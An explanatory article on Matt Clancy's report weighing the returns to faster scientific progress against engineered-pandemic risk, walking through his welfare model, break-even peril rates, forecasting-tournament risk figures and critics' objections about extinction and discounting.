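# Matt Clancy on the returns to science in the presence of technological risks

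## The question Clancy asked and how his model frames it

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* is a report by the economist Matt Clancy on whether faster scientific progress still does more good than harm when some discoveries could help people kill on a very large scale. Clancy published it in December 2023 and revised it in May 2024. Economists who study innovation mostly take the benefits of science for granted, and Clancy says he did too when he began. He worries that the past may stop being a good guide. New biological capabilities might let small groups engineer pandemics, and speeding up science in general would bring those capabilities sooner, along with new medicines. Clancy weighs the benefits against the dangers in an economic model, estimating the benefits from historical trends and the dangers from forecasts.

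### A funder's problem

The question came out of Clancy's job. In November 2022 he joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, to lead a new program on innovation policy. Open Philanthropy said the program aimed to drive economic growth "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technologies". The program supports metascience, the study and reform of how societies fund and organize research. Coefficient Giving also lists helping highly skilled people move to countries at the scientific frontier among its interests. In March 2025 the program became part of a larger one, Abundance & Growth, and after a competitive search the grantmaker chose Clancy to lead that too.

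Some of Clancy's colleagues doubted that speeding up science was a good idea. He illustrated their concern in a May 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his example, the program funds experiments in peer review and finds that a forecasting test identifies the reviewers who are best at recognizing good science. Research then goes about 10% faster, so after ten years science is a year ahead. A cheap genetic technology that is open to misuse now appears in year nine instead of year ten. That might mean only an extra year of danger, but Clancy added a worse possibility. If a very capable AI system was still going to arrive in year ten, and could have shown people how to contain the threat, then speeding up science would create a year of danger without a remedy, when otherwise both would have arrived together.

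Clancy told Rodriguez that the world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If reforms costing $1 billion a year made that money go 10% further (he made up the 10% for illustration), the gain would equal $36 billion of extra research a year. At $70 of social value for each dollar of research, the benefits to society would be worth roughly $2.5 trillion a year.

A negative answer would have led Open Philanthropy to redirect money, not to obstruct science. Clancy said the money would have gone either to causes unrelated to science, such as farm animal welfare, or to research chosen more carefully, which was already the funder's approach in biosecurity and AI. But many of the most valuable reforms cannot be targeted at particular research. A visa rule for skilled people, for example, applies to researchers in every field, and officials will not check whether each applicant's project is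 safe. Clancy wanted to know whether such reforms are worth pursuing anyway.

He considered only the dangers from biology. Life science makes up a large part of all science, and he told Rodriguez that AI is "not primarily driven by academic science". Companies set most of the pace in AI, so better peer review would do little to speed it up. A reader of Clancy's forum summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* (2024), questioned this choice. The reader pointed out that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2022 forecasting contest from which Clancy drew his risk figures, had rated AI as the greater danger. Clancy's reason seems sound for a funder deciding about scientific institutions, because a danger that arrives on the same date either way does not count against faster science, but it would be a poor reason for anyone weighing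 technological progress as a whole. AI still has a place in the model. Clancy thinks it may weaken an old safeguard, the long training that frontier biology demands, and a transformation of the world by AI is one of the events that would end his forecasts.

### Earlier thinking about dangerous progress

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, saw little hope in the obvious alternative of speeding up only the harmless sciences. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy worked for perhaps five years, and he expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. Clancy cites the essay and adds his own example. Video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once, and the web gathered a huge amount of text. Neither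 looked like a threat, but together they supplied the ingredients of large language models.

Economists have approached the problem using growth theory. In *Life and Growth*, Charles Jones (2016) modeled an economy in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them. As people get richer, the value they place on staying alive can rise faster than their consumption, so a society may come to prefer safety and accept growth well below what it could achieve. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that a civilization may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet wealthy enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first, but it also makes people willing to pay for protection sooner, which improves the chance of long-run survival. However, if the danger rises steeply with the scale of the economy and the returns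 to research fall off quickly, it may be impossible to avert a catastrophe.

Later versions of the paper strengthened the case for speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) added that acceleration shortens the time a civilization spends at each level of technology. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025) posted the abstract of the newest version, which has the same title. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

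Clancy's baseline model is harder on science than this. Progress brings the dangerous period on, and does nothing to bring it to a close.

### The terms of the comparison

Clancy uses "time of perils", a phrase Aschenbrenner had also used, to mean a future period in which new biological capabilities raise everyone's yearly risk of death. The term does not cover risks from AI itself. Once the period begins, each person faces an extra yearly probability *d*, the peril rate, of dying from an engineered pandemic. At a peril rate of 0.1%, one person in a thousand dies this way in an average year.

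An epistemic regime is a period in which past trends still help predict what a policy will do. Transformative AI, a nuclear war that brought down civilization, or a large enough break in the economy would end the present one. Clancy assigns a probability *p* of 0.98 to the present regime lasting through any given year. He also initially assumes that life after it ends will be the same whether or not science gained a year beforehand, so everything past that point cancels out. This makes *p* work as a 2% discount rate, and an effect fifty years away counts for about 36% of the same effect today. Clancy discounts later effects because he is less confident about what a policy will do for people born in 2100, though he gives them the same moral weight as people alive now.

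The possibility that the regime will end also explains why delay has value. In the forum summary, Clancy writes that delay is good in his model because people may never have to go through the time of perils. His baseline has the danger starting in about 15 years. At 2% a year, there is a 26% chance that the present regime ends before then, and delaying the danger by another year raises that chance by about 1.5 percentage points. Delay also helps if the regime lasts long enough for the danger to start. The model assumes that the pace of science doesn't affect when the regime ends, so a time of perils that starts a year later is a year shorter. Von Neumann thought that separating harmful from useful technology would help only if the separation lasted, but in this model even a one-year delay has value. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about when the regime ends. If faster science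 also brought forward the end of the danger, as Aschenbrenner's work suggests it might, delay would help much less and could even do harm.

Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. For each, he adds up the welfare of everyone on Earth in every year from now on. If the total is higher without the pause, the year of science was worth having. The hypothetical pause stands in for the funder's real decision, assuming that a year of progress gained through better institutions is worth about as much as an average year of progress today.

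Clancy converts the difference into an impact multiple that a grantmaker can use, which is the welfare produced by a dollar spent on science divided by the welfare from giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The most visible change in the May 2024 revision was to this figure. Clancy's preferred value was 220 in the forum summary, which describes the first version, and is roughly 60 in the revised report.

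### A parent, a child and a grandchild

Clancy introduces the arithmetic with the example of a parent who knows that the time of perils will begin on the day their child is born. The parent can slow science down enough to delay the danger by one year, but cannot prevent it.

Let *U* be the welfare of a whole lifetime. If science goes ahead, the child spends one more year at the peril rate and so loses *U* with probability *d*. A child who dies also has no child of their own, so the grandchild's lifetime is lost as well. The expected loss from the year of science is therefore 2*dU*.

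Only the grandchild gains from it. Discoveries take decades to become technologies and to spread around the world, while a pandemic can cross borders in weeks. The gain has two parts:

- **Income.** Clancy measures welfare by the logarithm of income, on a scale where a healthy year at today's income is worth 2 units. He estimates that a year of science leaves incomes 0.25% higher in every later year. The logarithm of 1.0025 is about 0.0025, and 0.0025 divided by 2 is 0.125%.
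- **Health.** World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise, or about 0.19 years. Without that contribution life expectancy would have been 72.61 years, and 72.8 is 0.261% more.

The two together raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.386%. Science breaks even when the cost equals the gain:

2*dU* = (0.125% + 0.261%) × *U*

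*d* = 0.386% / 2 ≈ 0.19%

Clancy rounds this to 0.2% a year. The parent should slow science down if the peril rate is higher than that and leave science alone if it is lower. In a world of 8 billion people, the break-even rate means about 15 million deaths in an average year, or 1.5 times the estimated 10 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021. Clancy doubts that the income and health gains are much less than half or much more than twice his estimates, which would put the break-even rate between 0.1% and 0.4%.

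The result also depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If they care about a great-grandchild too, the loss rises to 3*dU, but two generations now enjoy the gain, and the break-even rises to 0.26%. With one more generation it is 0.29%. Only the child faces the extra year of danger, while every later generation gets the gain, so the break-even keeps rising towards the full 0.386%. This assumes that the gains last. Clancy notes that if they fade, looking further ahead may count against science instead.

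Clancy acknowledges that the family example is crude, but his full model gives similar break-even rates of 0.13% to 0.15%. The XPT forecasts imply a peril rate of 0.002% to 0.04%, well below all of these break-even rates. Counting only deaths, Clancy therefore finds that the expected returns to science are strongly positive.

Clancy limits that finding to dangers that stop short of human extinction. In the example, a death means losing two lifetimes, but a pandemic that ended civilization would mean losing all the lifetimes that might have followed. What happens after the present regime also no longer cancels out, because an extinct humanity would never reach it. With extinction included, Clancy writes, the case for science becomes "considerably murkier". It depends on how much the long-run future is worth and on which of two very different sets of extinction forecasts is more accurate.

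## What a year of science is worth, and the death rate that would cancel it

Clancy's full model replaces the family with the population of the world, and it has two versions. He can solve the simpler one with pen and paper, which makes it easier to see where the numbers come from, but he trusts the second more. The two versions give very different estimates of how much a year of science is worth, but similar estimates of the death rate that would cancel it.

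### How Clancy measures welfare

A living person's welfare in a given year is

*u* = 2 + ln(income that year / income today)

and a person who has died gets zero. At today's income the logarithm is zero, which leaves the 2 units from the family example. Doubling someone's income adds 0.69, however rich or poor they were to begin with. Clancy took the value of 2 from Open Philanthropy's moral assumptions. It means that saving one healthy year of life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. A funder who valued life less would see a smaller health benefit from science, but would also count the pandemic deaths for less.

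Under this formula, saving a life in a richer future counts for more than saving one today, which Clancy acknowledges is awkward. He thinks it matters little here, because in the model everyone alive in the same year has the same income, and the 2% discount outweighs the effect of growth.

### What goes into the model

Clancy assumes that a year of science takes 74 years to affect the average person. He allows 20 years for a discovery to become a working technology and another 54 for the technology to spread around the world. The delay between research funding and productivity growth in related industries supports the 20-year figure, as does the age of the scientific papers that patents cite. Clancy has all the benefits arrive at once, though in reality they would arrive gradually, some much sooner and some later.

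American income per head has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. Roughly half of that growth came from sources that may run out, such as rising levels of education, so Clancy attributes 1% a year to scientific and technological progress. He assumes that a year without science would cut this to 0.75% for one year, so he counts a year of science as a 0.25% gain in income.

Clancy's estimate that a pause in science would cut technological progress by a quarter rests partly on evidence and partly on guesswork. About 24% of patents cite scientific papers directly, and Clancy takes these to be worth 25% more than average, which makes them 30% of the value of new technology. He assumes "a bit arbitrarily" that a pause would halve progress on them. Another 50% of the value comes from inventions that depend on science indirectly, and he assumes that progress on those would slow by a fifth. Half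 of 30% plus a fifth of 50% gives the total of 25%. In a 1990 study, the economist James Adams credited science with between 57% and 136% of productivity growth in American manufacturing from 1953 to 1966. Clancy gave this study little weight because its data and methods are old, but if Adams was even roughly right, Clancy's estimate of the income gain from science is much too low.

The global death rate fell by about 0.075 deaths per thousand people per year between 1985 and 2019. Economists who studied deaths among young children attributed 68% to 80% of the improvement to "technical progress", their label for whatever income, education and doctors didn't explain. Clancy's own judgement is that 50% of the fall in the global death rate came directly from science. He adds an eighth of the other half because science also causes some of the economic growth that improves health, which brings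 the total to 56%.

Clancy's figure for yearly spending on science, $357 billion before rounding, covers only basic research and excludes company product development. He took the share of research budgets that goes to basic research in China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and applied it to the world total.

### The calculation by hand

Clancy splits the difference between the two worlds into four terms:

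- **Peril** is the welfare lost between the start of the danger, around year 15, and the arrival of the benefits in year 74. Science has brought the danger forward by a year and given nothing back yet.
- **Income** is the value of being 0.25% richer in every year after that.
- **Health** is the value of the extra years of life, with income held at its level when the benefits arrive.
- **Interaction** is a bonus on those extra years, because incomes keep growing and later years of life are therefore worth more.

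With no time of perils, *d* is zero and the first term disappears. The income term is then a matter of multiplying four numbers.

The calculation starts with 8.05 billion people. The population grows by 0.6% a year, so by year 74 it is 1.56 times as large, but there is only a 22% chance that the present epistemic regime has lasted that long. Multiplying the two gives (0.98 × 1.006)^74 = 0.349. Each person alive then accounts for 69.7 discounted future years of life, their own and their descendants'. (This is the infinite sum 0.98585 + 0.98585² + 0.98585³ + …, where 0.98585 is the yearly discount multiplied by population growth after a pause.) In each of those years, science has added 0.0025 to welfare.

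8.05 billion × 0.349 × 69.7 × 0.0025 ≈ 489 million units of welfare

Clancy converts this into an impact multiple by dividing it by the $357 billion spent and then by 1/50,000, which is how much an extra $1 raises the logarithm of a $50,000 income.

489 million × 50,000 / 357 billion ≈ 68

The health term works in much the same way. In the simple model, falling birth rates and falling death rates offset each other, so the population grows at a steady 0.6%. A one-year pause leaves the death rate permanently higher than it would have been, which lowers growth to 0.5967%. As a result, each person alive in year 74 loses about 0.16 future life-years. By then, income growth has raised the value of a year of life from 2 to 2.75.

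8.05 billion × 0.349 × 0.162 × 2.75 ≈ 1.25 billion units, or a multiple of 175

The interaction term adds 88, bringing the total to 331. About four-fifths of the value therefore comes from longer lives and the resulting larger population.

Clancy's health figures seem to contain an error. If science accounts for 56% of the yearly fall in the death rate, a pause should remove 56% of that fall, and growth should drop to 0.5958%. Clancy's 0.5967% removes only 44%, the share he doesn't credit to science. With the larger drop, the total would be about 405 instead of 331. The error understates the value of science under Clancy's own assumptions, so it doesn't undermine his conclusion. It also doesn't affect the second model, where he applies the 56% correctly.

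### Adding the danger

Clancy then adds the two peril rates he derived from the XPT forecasts. The superforecasters' rate, 0.0021% a year, lowers the total from 331 to 326. The domain experts' rate, 0.0385% a year, lowers it to 239.

Only about a third of that second drop comes from the peril term, and the rest is spread over the other three terms. In the simple model, people who die in the extra year of danger have no further children, so the population is still smaller when the benefits arrive. And when everyone faces a higher risk of death, fewer people live to enjoy the benefits of science.

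The total reaches zero at a peril rate of 0.1545%. In today's population that would be about 12 million deaths in an average year. The domain experts' rate is a quarter of this and the superforecasters' is about one seventy-fourth. (Correcting the slip would move the break-even to roughly 0.18%.)

Clancy tested what he considers an implausible worst case, in which the danger begins at once unless science pauses. With the domain experts' rate, the total falls by 5%, from 239 to 227. It falls because the extra year of danger comes today instead of 15 years from now, so it is no longer discounted over those 15 years, and because everyone spends longer at risk before the benefits arrive. Both effects are small because the rate is only 0.0385%. An early start would reduce the total more if the peril rate were near break-even.

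### A second model with fewer people in it

Clancy has two complaints about the simple model. The first is that a one-year pause in science slows population growth forever, and since the loss compounds, the result depends heavily on people who will live centuries from now. The United Nations' central projection has world population shrinking by 2100, rather than growing by 0.6% a year as in the model. Clancy is also unsure, on ethical grounds, whether the model should treat a person never being born as exactly as great a loss as a person dying.

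In the second model, Clancy fixes births at 130 million a year, whether or not science pauses, so that any loss of life comes from early death. He bases survival at each age on American life tables, shifted back in time to match world life expectancy, and assumes that medical progress yields less and less over the centuries. The population levels off at around 13 billion. A year without science sets health back by about seven months. The model is too complicated to solve by hand, so he wrote a program that simulates 3,000 years.

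The multiple is now 69 with no danger, 68 with the superforecasters' peril rate and 48 with the domain experts'. The value of science has fallen by four-fifths, but the break-even rate has fallen only from 0.1545% to 0.1315%, which is about 11 million deaths a year in today's population.

This is because fixing births also reduces the loss from each death. In the simple model, a pandemic death removes a person and all their descendants. In the second, it removes only the rest of that person's life, because the same number of babies are born every year regardless. The loss from going from no danger to the domain experts' rate is 92 points in the simple model and 21 in the second, a fall of 77%. The benefit of science falls from 331 to 69, or by 79%. Break-even depends on the ratio of benefit to loss, which barely changes because both shrink by nearly the same proportion.

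Clancy prefers the second model for estimating the value of science. Its population path is closer to what demographers expect, and it relies less on the distant future, about which he is least confident. It also makes the health and income benefits roughly equal, which is similar to the economist William Nordhaus's 2005 estimate that longer lives had been worth about as much as all other growth in consumption. Clancy concedes that the second model understates the returns for anyone who thinks a larger population is good in itself, and he suspects the true returns lie between the two models' estimates.

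### Why older figures are so much higher

*Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* gives the multiple of 220 and a break-even range of 0.2% to 0.5%, both from the 2023 version of the model.

| | Simple model, 2023 | Simple model, revised | Second model, 2023 | Second model, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 645 | 331 | 239 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' *d* (0.0021%) | 639 | 326 | 238 | 68 |
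| Domain experts' *d* (0.0385%) | 545 | 239 | 219 | 48 |
| Break-even *d* | 0.32% | 0.1545% | 0.49% | 0.1315% |

The important change was the lag. In 2023 Clancy assumed that a discovery took 20 years to become a technology and then spread instantly, so the benefits reached the whole world in year 20, the same year the danger began. In the revision the benefits take 74 years and the danger begins 59 years earlier. With the old lag, the factor of 0.349 in the hand calculation would have been 0.75, and this difference alone accounts for the fall in the income term from 150 to 68.

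Clancy rewrote his introductory example to match. In the first version, one person both faced the extra year of danger and enjoyed the benefits of the extra science, and broke even at about 0.4%. The revised version uses a parent, child and grandchild, because the benefits take so long to arrive that they mostly go to someone other than the person who faced the danger.

The longer lag reduced the benefits more in the second model, because its health gains shrink with time and now start 54 years later. The harm from the danger hardly changed in either model. Clancy's overall conclusion still held, but by a much thinner margin. In his preferred model, the break-even rate fell from almost 13 times the domain experts' forecast to about 3.4 times. The superforecasters' rate would still have to be more than 60 times higher to reach break-even, but an error of a factor of four in the domain experts'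 figure would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and an error of that size doesn't seem far-fetched.

### From a multiple to a grant budget

Clancy's funding example used a multiple of 70, slightly above the revised report's 60. At 70, a 10% improvement in science would return about 2,500 times the cost of the reforms. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that the return was "like 2,000 times as good" and that this calculation underlies the innovation policy program.

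Most of the return in that calculation comes from leverage. A commenter on Clancy's forum post pointed out that Open Philanthropy had historically expected its grants in global health and wellbeing to reach a multiple of about 1,000. Paying for more basic research reaches only 60 or 70. A $1 billion reform would need to make the world's science about 4% more productive to reach 1,000, or about 6% if the domain experts are right about the danger. Whether the program reaches that multiple therefore depends on how much such reforms can achieve, which Clancy's model does not estimate.

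Clancy has continued to write about sums of this size, including in an April 2026 newsletter post titled *A little progress is worth a trillion* (Clancy 2026).

Other economists' estimates look smaller at first. Coefficient Giving's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* cites a calculation by Benjamin Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society. In *May 2025 Updates*, Clancy (2025) gives their result as a 67% yearly return. The two figures express the same result, because 67 cents a year forever, discounted at 5%, is worth a little over $13 today.

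Much of the gap between 14 and 70 comes from what each estimate includes. Jones and Summers average over all research and development, most of which companies do, while Clancy divides by basic research alone. He also includes people everywhere, and Coefficient Giving cites the spread of ideas between countries as one reason his estimate is larger. His $70 is also measured in dollars given to people who earn $50,000, not in extra output. Raising every income on Earth by 0.25% would add roughly $260 billion to a year's output, but Clancy values it the same as $1 trillion given to people at that income, because most of those who gain are much poorer and a dollar does more for them.

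More recently, in 2023, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated the social return on American public research outside defense at 140% to 210% a year. Clancy warns that this looks dramatically different from the 67% result only "at first glance".

Neither pair of economists subtracts anything for future catastrophes. Both base their estimates on past productivity growth, which can't reflect a kind of pandemic that hasn't happened yet. For dangers short of extinction, this omission may matter less than other choices in the calculation. The domain experts' peril rate reduces the value of science by 30% in Clancy's second model, whereas his revision, which assumes a longer wait for the benefits, reduced the value by 70%.

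## Where the risk figures come from, and how extinction changes the answer

The two peril rates in these calculations come from the XPT. About 170 people took part, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists from universities, research labs and think tanks. Clancy thinks their answers are the best forecasts anyone could feasibly have gathered, and that critics should have to show why other numbers are better. The two groups disagree most about extinction, and using one group's extinction forecasts instead of the other's can reverse the answer.

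### The tournament

Participants answered 59 questions about long-run threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group for a second round of debate, and finally everyone saw what the other groups had written. Participants could revise their forecasts after every stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

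Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 any time soon, the organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

Two of the questions asked how likely it was that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. These were the median answers at the end of the debate:

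| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen, domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Other pathogen, domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Clancy converted these into yearly chances to see whether the forecasters expected anything like a time of perils. For engineered pandemics, the domain experts' yearly figure rises from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and the superforecasters' rises from 0.04% to 0.06%. He calls this weak evidence, because most of the changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the medians, and only 14 of the domain experts worked on biosecurity. The experts also expected natural pandemics to become about 50% more likely, so some of the rise may be unrelated to engineering.

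### From forecasts to yearly risks

Clancy gets from these answers to *d* and *d_x*, the extinction rate, in three steps.

Clancy first excludes futures in which the present epistemic regime ends early. Someone might give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 because they expect AI to have transformed the world by then, but the model uses the risk while the regime lasts. He inferred each group's probability of such an ending from its forecasts of human extinction and of world economic growth above 15% a year. The adjustment raises the domain experts' figure from 10.25% to 14.62% and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.16%.

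Next he fits a path in which the yearly risk jumps when the time of perils begins. Several combinations of dates and risk levels match the forecasts. Clancy chose ones that err towards more danger without implying that it would be very brief, with the start around 2037 or 2038. His model then keeps the risk high until that period ends, which is more pessimistic than the forecasts. Even after the first adjustment, the domain experts' estimate of the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century.

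The last step is to estimate how many people the pandemics would kill. A follow-up survey asked how likely an engineered pandemic was to kill 10% or 100% of humanity. Clancy assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction kill 20%. He also assumes that nobody could cause extinction this way before the time of perils, which makes delaying that period more valuable.

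By the superforecasters' estimates, a person's yearly risk of dying from an engineered pandemic roughly doubles when the danger starts, from 0.002% to 0.0041%. By the domain experts' estimates, it rises sixfold, from 0.0075% to 0.046%. The peril rate *d* is this increase in yearly risk. The extinction rate *d_x* is 0.00016% a year for superforecasters, or 1 in 625,000, and 0.02286% for domain experts, or 1 in 4,375.

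The experts' peril rate is 18 times the superforecasters', but their extinction rate is 143 times as high. The groups disagree far more about whether an engineered pandemic could kill everybody than about how often engineered pandemics will happen. If *d* includes the deaths in an extinction, as it appears to, extinction accounts for about 59% of the added deaths on the experts' figures and 8% on the superforecasters'. *d_x* depends on what a small number of specialists thought about an event with no precedent, and Clancy's assumed averages of 2% and 20% have no effect on it.

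### The cost of one more dangerous year

Counting extinction gives a year of science an extra cost, because the added year of danger also puts at risk everything after the present regime. Let *V* be the value of that future. Clancy gives the extra cost as

cost = *d_x* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *d_x*)) × *V*

The middle fraction is the chance that humanity survives the time of perils and reaches a new regime. When *p* is 0.98, this chance is 0.99 with the experts' extinction rate and almost exactly 1 with the superforecasters', so the loss is close to *d_x* × *V*.

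To compare this with the benefits, Clancy measures both in world-years. One world-year is 8 billion people times 2 units of welfare, or 16 billion units. His second model, with the superforecasters' peril rate, gives a year of science an impact multiple of 68. Each point of the multiple equals $357 billion divided by 50,000, or 7.14 million units of welfare.

68 × 7.14 million / 16 billion ≈ 0.03 world-years

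The benefit of a year of science is about 0.03 world-years, or 11 days of the world's present welfare. Dividing that by the superforecasters' extinction rate, 0.0000016, gives a break-even value for the future of about 19,000 world-years. If the future is worth more than that, the year of science does more harm than good. The experts' higher peril rate cuts the benefit to about 0.021 world-years, or eight days, and their extinction rate lowers the break-even value to 95 world-years.

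| | Yearly extinction rate | Break-even future, simple model | Break-even future, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 91,000 world-years | 19,000 world-years |
| Domain experts | 0.02286% | 472 world-years | 95 world-years |

For comparison, Clancy estimates that the welfare people can expect before the present regime ends is worth about 94 world-years. So if everything after the regime ends is worth about as much as that, science fails the test on the experts' figures.

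His formula seems to overstate the harm somewhat. It leaves out the 26% chance that the regime ends during the 15 years before the danger begins, in which case the extra year of peril never happens. Including that chance would raise the second model's break-evens by about a third, to roughly 26,000 and 130 world-years. The gap between the two groups would be as wide as before.

### Superforecasters or domain experts

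Clancy puts the odds at about three to one that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, and he gives three reasons.

Participants were rewarded for predicting other people's answers. The superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that the people who best understood the other side's arguments tended to expect less risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, which gives an advantage to anyone whose own view is near the middle. Because the middle of the group was low, this could explain some of the pattern even if the low forecasters didn't understand the arguments any better.

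Clancy also noticed that pessimism about one risk went with pessimism about unrelated ones. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave a 0.01% chance. Worry about AI shouldn't make an asteroid more likely, so some participants' general outlook is affecting their estimates. Clancy suspects the experts are the biased ones, because gloomy people may be drawn to study catastrophes and get little feedback when they are wrong. He says he can't see why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments. But one possible reason is that most dramatic things don't happen within a year or two, so a forecaster who habitually bets on the status quo will usually score well.

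His remaining reason is the experts' track record, which he admits is scant evidence. Rhys (2023) asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programs two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges. Closer to the subject is a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman and colleagues, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. Clancy takes this as support for the lower numbers, but if 2.75 was the right expectation and the attacks were independent, there was still about a 24% chance of one or none.

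Later evidence weakens the case for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, has scored the questions that have come due. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports no significant overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship with how much long-run risk a person foresaw. This doesn't prove the experts right about pandemics, but the superforecasters' mistake about AI was the kind people would make if they habitually bet on the status quo.

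The institute has also collected newer forecasts of biological risk, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a team of leading virologists on a problem-solving test, though safeguards could bring it back to about 0.4%. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. Superforecasters and specialists have tended to roughly agree on questions about AI and biological risk. However, an epidemic of 100,000 deaths is about 800 times smaller than one that kills 1% of humanity, so agreement about it is little evidence about extinction, where the XPT groups differed most. The study is more informative about timing, since 2037 looks late for the start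 of the time of perils if AI is what starts it.

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, published several evaluations of Clancy's report in November 2024, including *Evaluation 1* by Mike Hinge (2024) and *Evaluation 3* by Gregory Lewis (2024). Clancy (2024) published an *Authors' response* that December. The Unjournal's *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*, a later plan for comparing AI reviewers with human ones, briefly summarizes the main criticisms. The human evaluators were not convinced that the superforecasters deserved priority over the domain experts. The institute's scoring has since made that criticism look stronger.

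Even Clancy's own odds don't justify using the superforecasters' break-even. If there is a one in four chance that the experts are right, the average extinction rate is about 0.0058% a year, and nearly all of that comes from the experts' estimate. The break-even future is then about 480 world-years, compared with 19,000 using the superforecasters' estimate alone. This calculation leaves out his other grounds for optimism, such as the chance that a pause would come too late to delay the danger. Someone who thinks the superforecasters are probably right still has to take the experts' estimate seriously, because it is so much larger.

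### How much future there is to lose

Whether 95 or 19,000 world-years is a lot depends on what someone expects of the future and how they value it. Clancy mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen once said a human population of around 10 billion would last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. A future of a few centuries would exceed the experts' break-even and fall far short of the superforecasters'. If people become ten times as rich, a year of life is worth 2 + ln(10), or 4.3 units instead of 2, so about half as many years are needed to break even.

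Clancy also expresses the break-evens as discount rates, assuming a constant population and income growth of 1% a year. That future is worth 19,000 world-years at a welfare discount rate of 0.05% a year, and 95 at 1.4%. The same formula gives about 1,750 world-years at 0.2%, the rate Tom Davidson used in a 2022 report on the returns to research. At 2% it gives only 62, so science would pass the test even on the experts' figures.

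In comments on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to this kind of discounting. At 1% a year, the welfare of a civilization 10,000 years away counts for almost nothing. Habryka argued that, by the same logic, people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of present civilization for a slightly better meal.

Other commenters defended discounting as a way to represent ignorance. One wrote that it is hard to forecast even ten years ahead, and much harder to know how an action today will affect the world in 10,000 years. Another pointed out that ancient people had no power to cause extinction, and no way of knowing that giving up a meal would prevent it. Habryka accepted that discounting can stand in for uncertainty over short periods, but suggested that the rate should fall over time, perhaps from 1% for the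 next few years to 0.1% for some centuries and 0.01% after that. He added that extinction is a special case. Most effects of a policy become harder to trace over time, but if humanity dies out, we can be fairly sure that there will be no human welfare a million years later.

That seems right about extinction, but it doesn't undermine Clancy's break-evens. His model applies the 2% discount to welfare within the present regime, where the benefits of science arise, and not to *V*. The model leaves the value of the future open, and the discount rates above only translate a given value into more familiar terms. Anyone who rejects those rates can put in a larger *V* and see the result.

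The Unjournal's evaluators also complained that Clancy did not adequately justify his discount rate or treat discounting consistently. His 2% rate adds up three rough guesses: 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for a major economic break and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI. The XPT forecasts, which he relies on for the pandemic risks, imply only 0.05% to 0.7% a year. He chose the higher figure knowing that it gives less weight to the distant benefits of science and so favors a pause. A lower rate would make science look better within the present regime and would also raise the break-even futures.

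Habryka's other objection is harder to answer. Clancy writes in his summary that, on the superforecasters' figures, the future would need a "very very high" value before science became a bad bet. Habryka replied that the future could easily be worth more than 100,000 world-years, which is roughly the simple model's break-even point. If people settle in space and the population grows to 10,000 times its present size, ten years at that size would add up to 100,000 world-years. Habryka said he didn't particularly favor halting science, but he didn't find the report's reasoning against halting it convincing.

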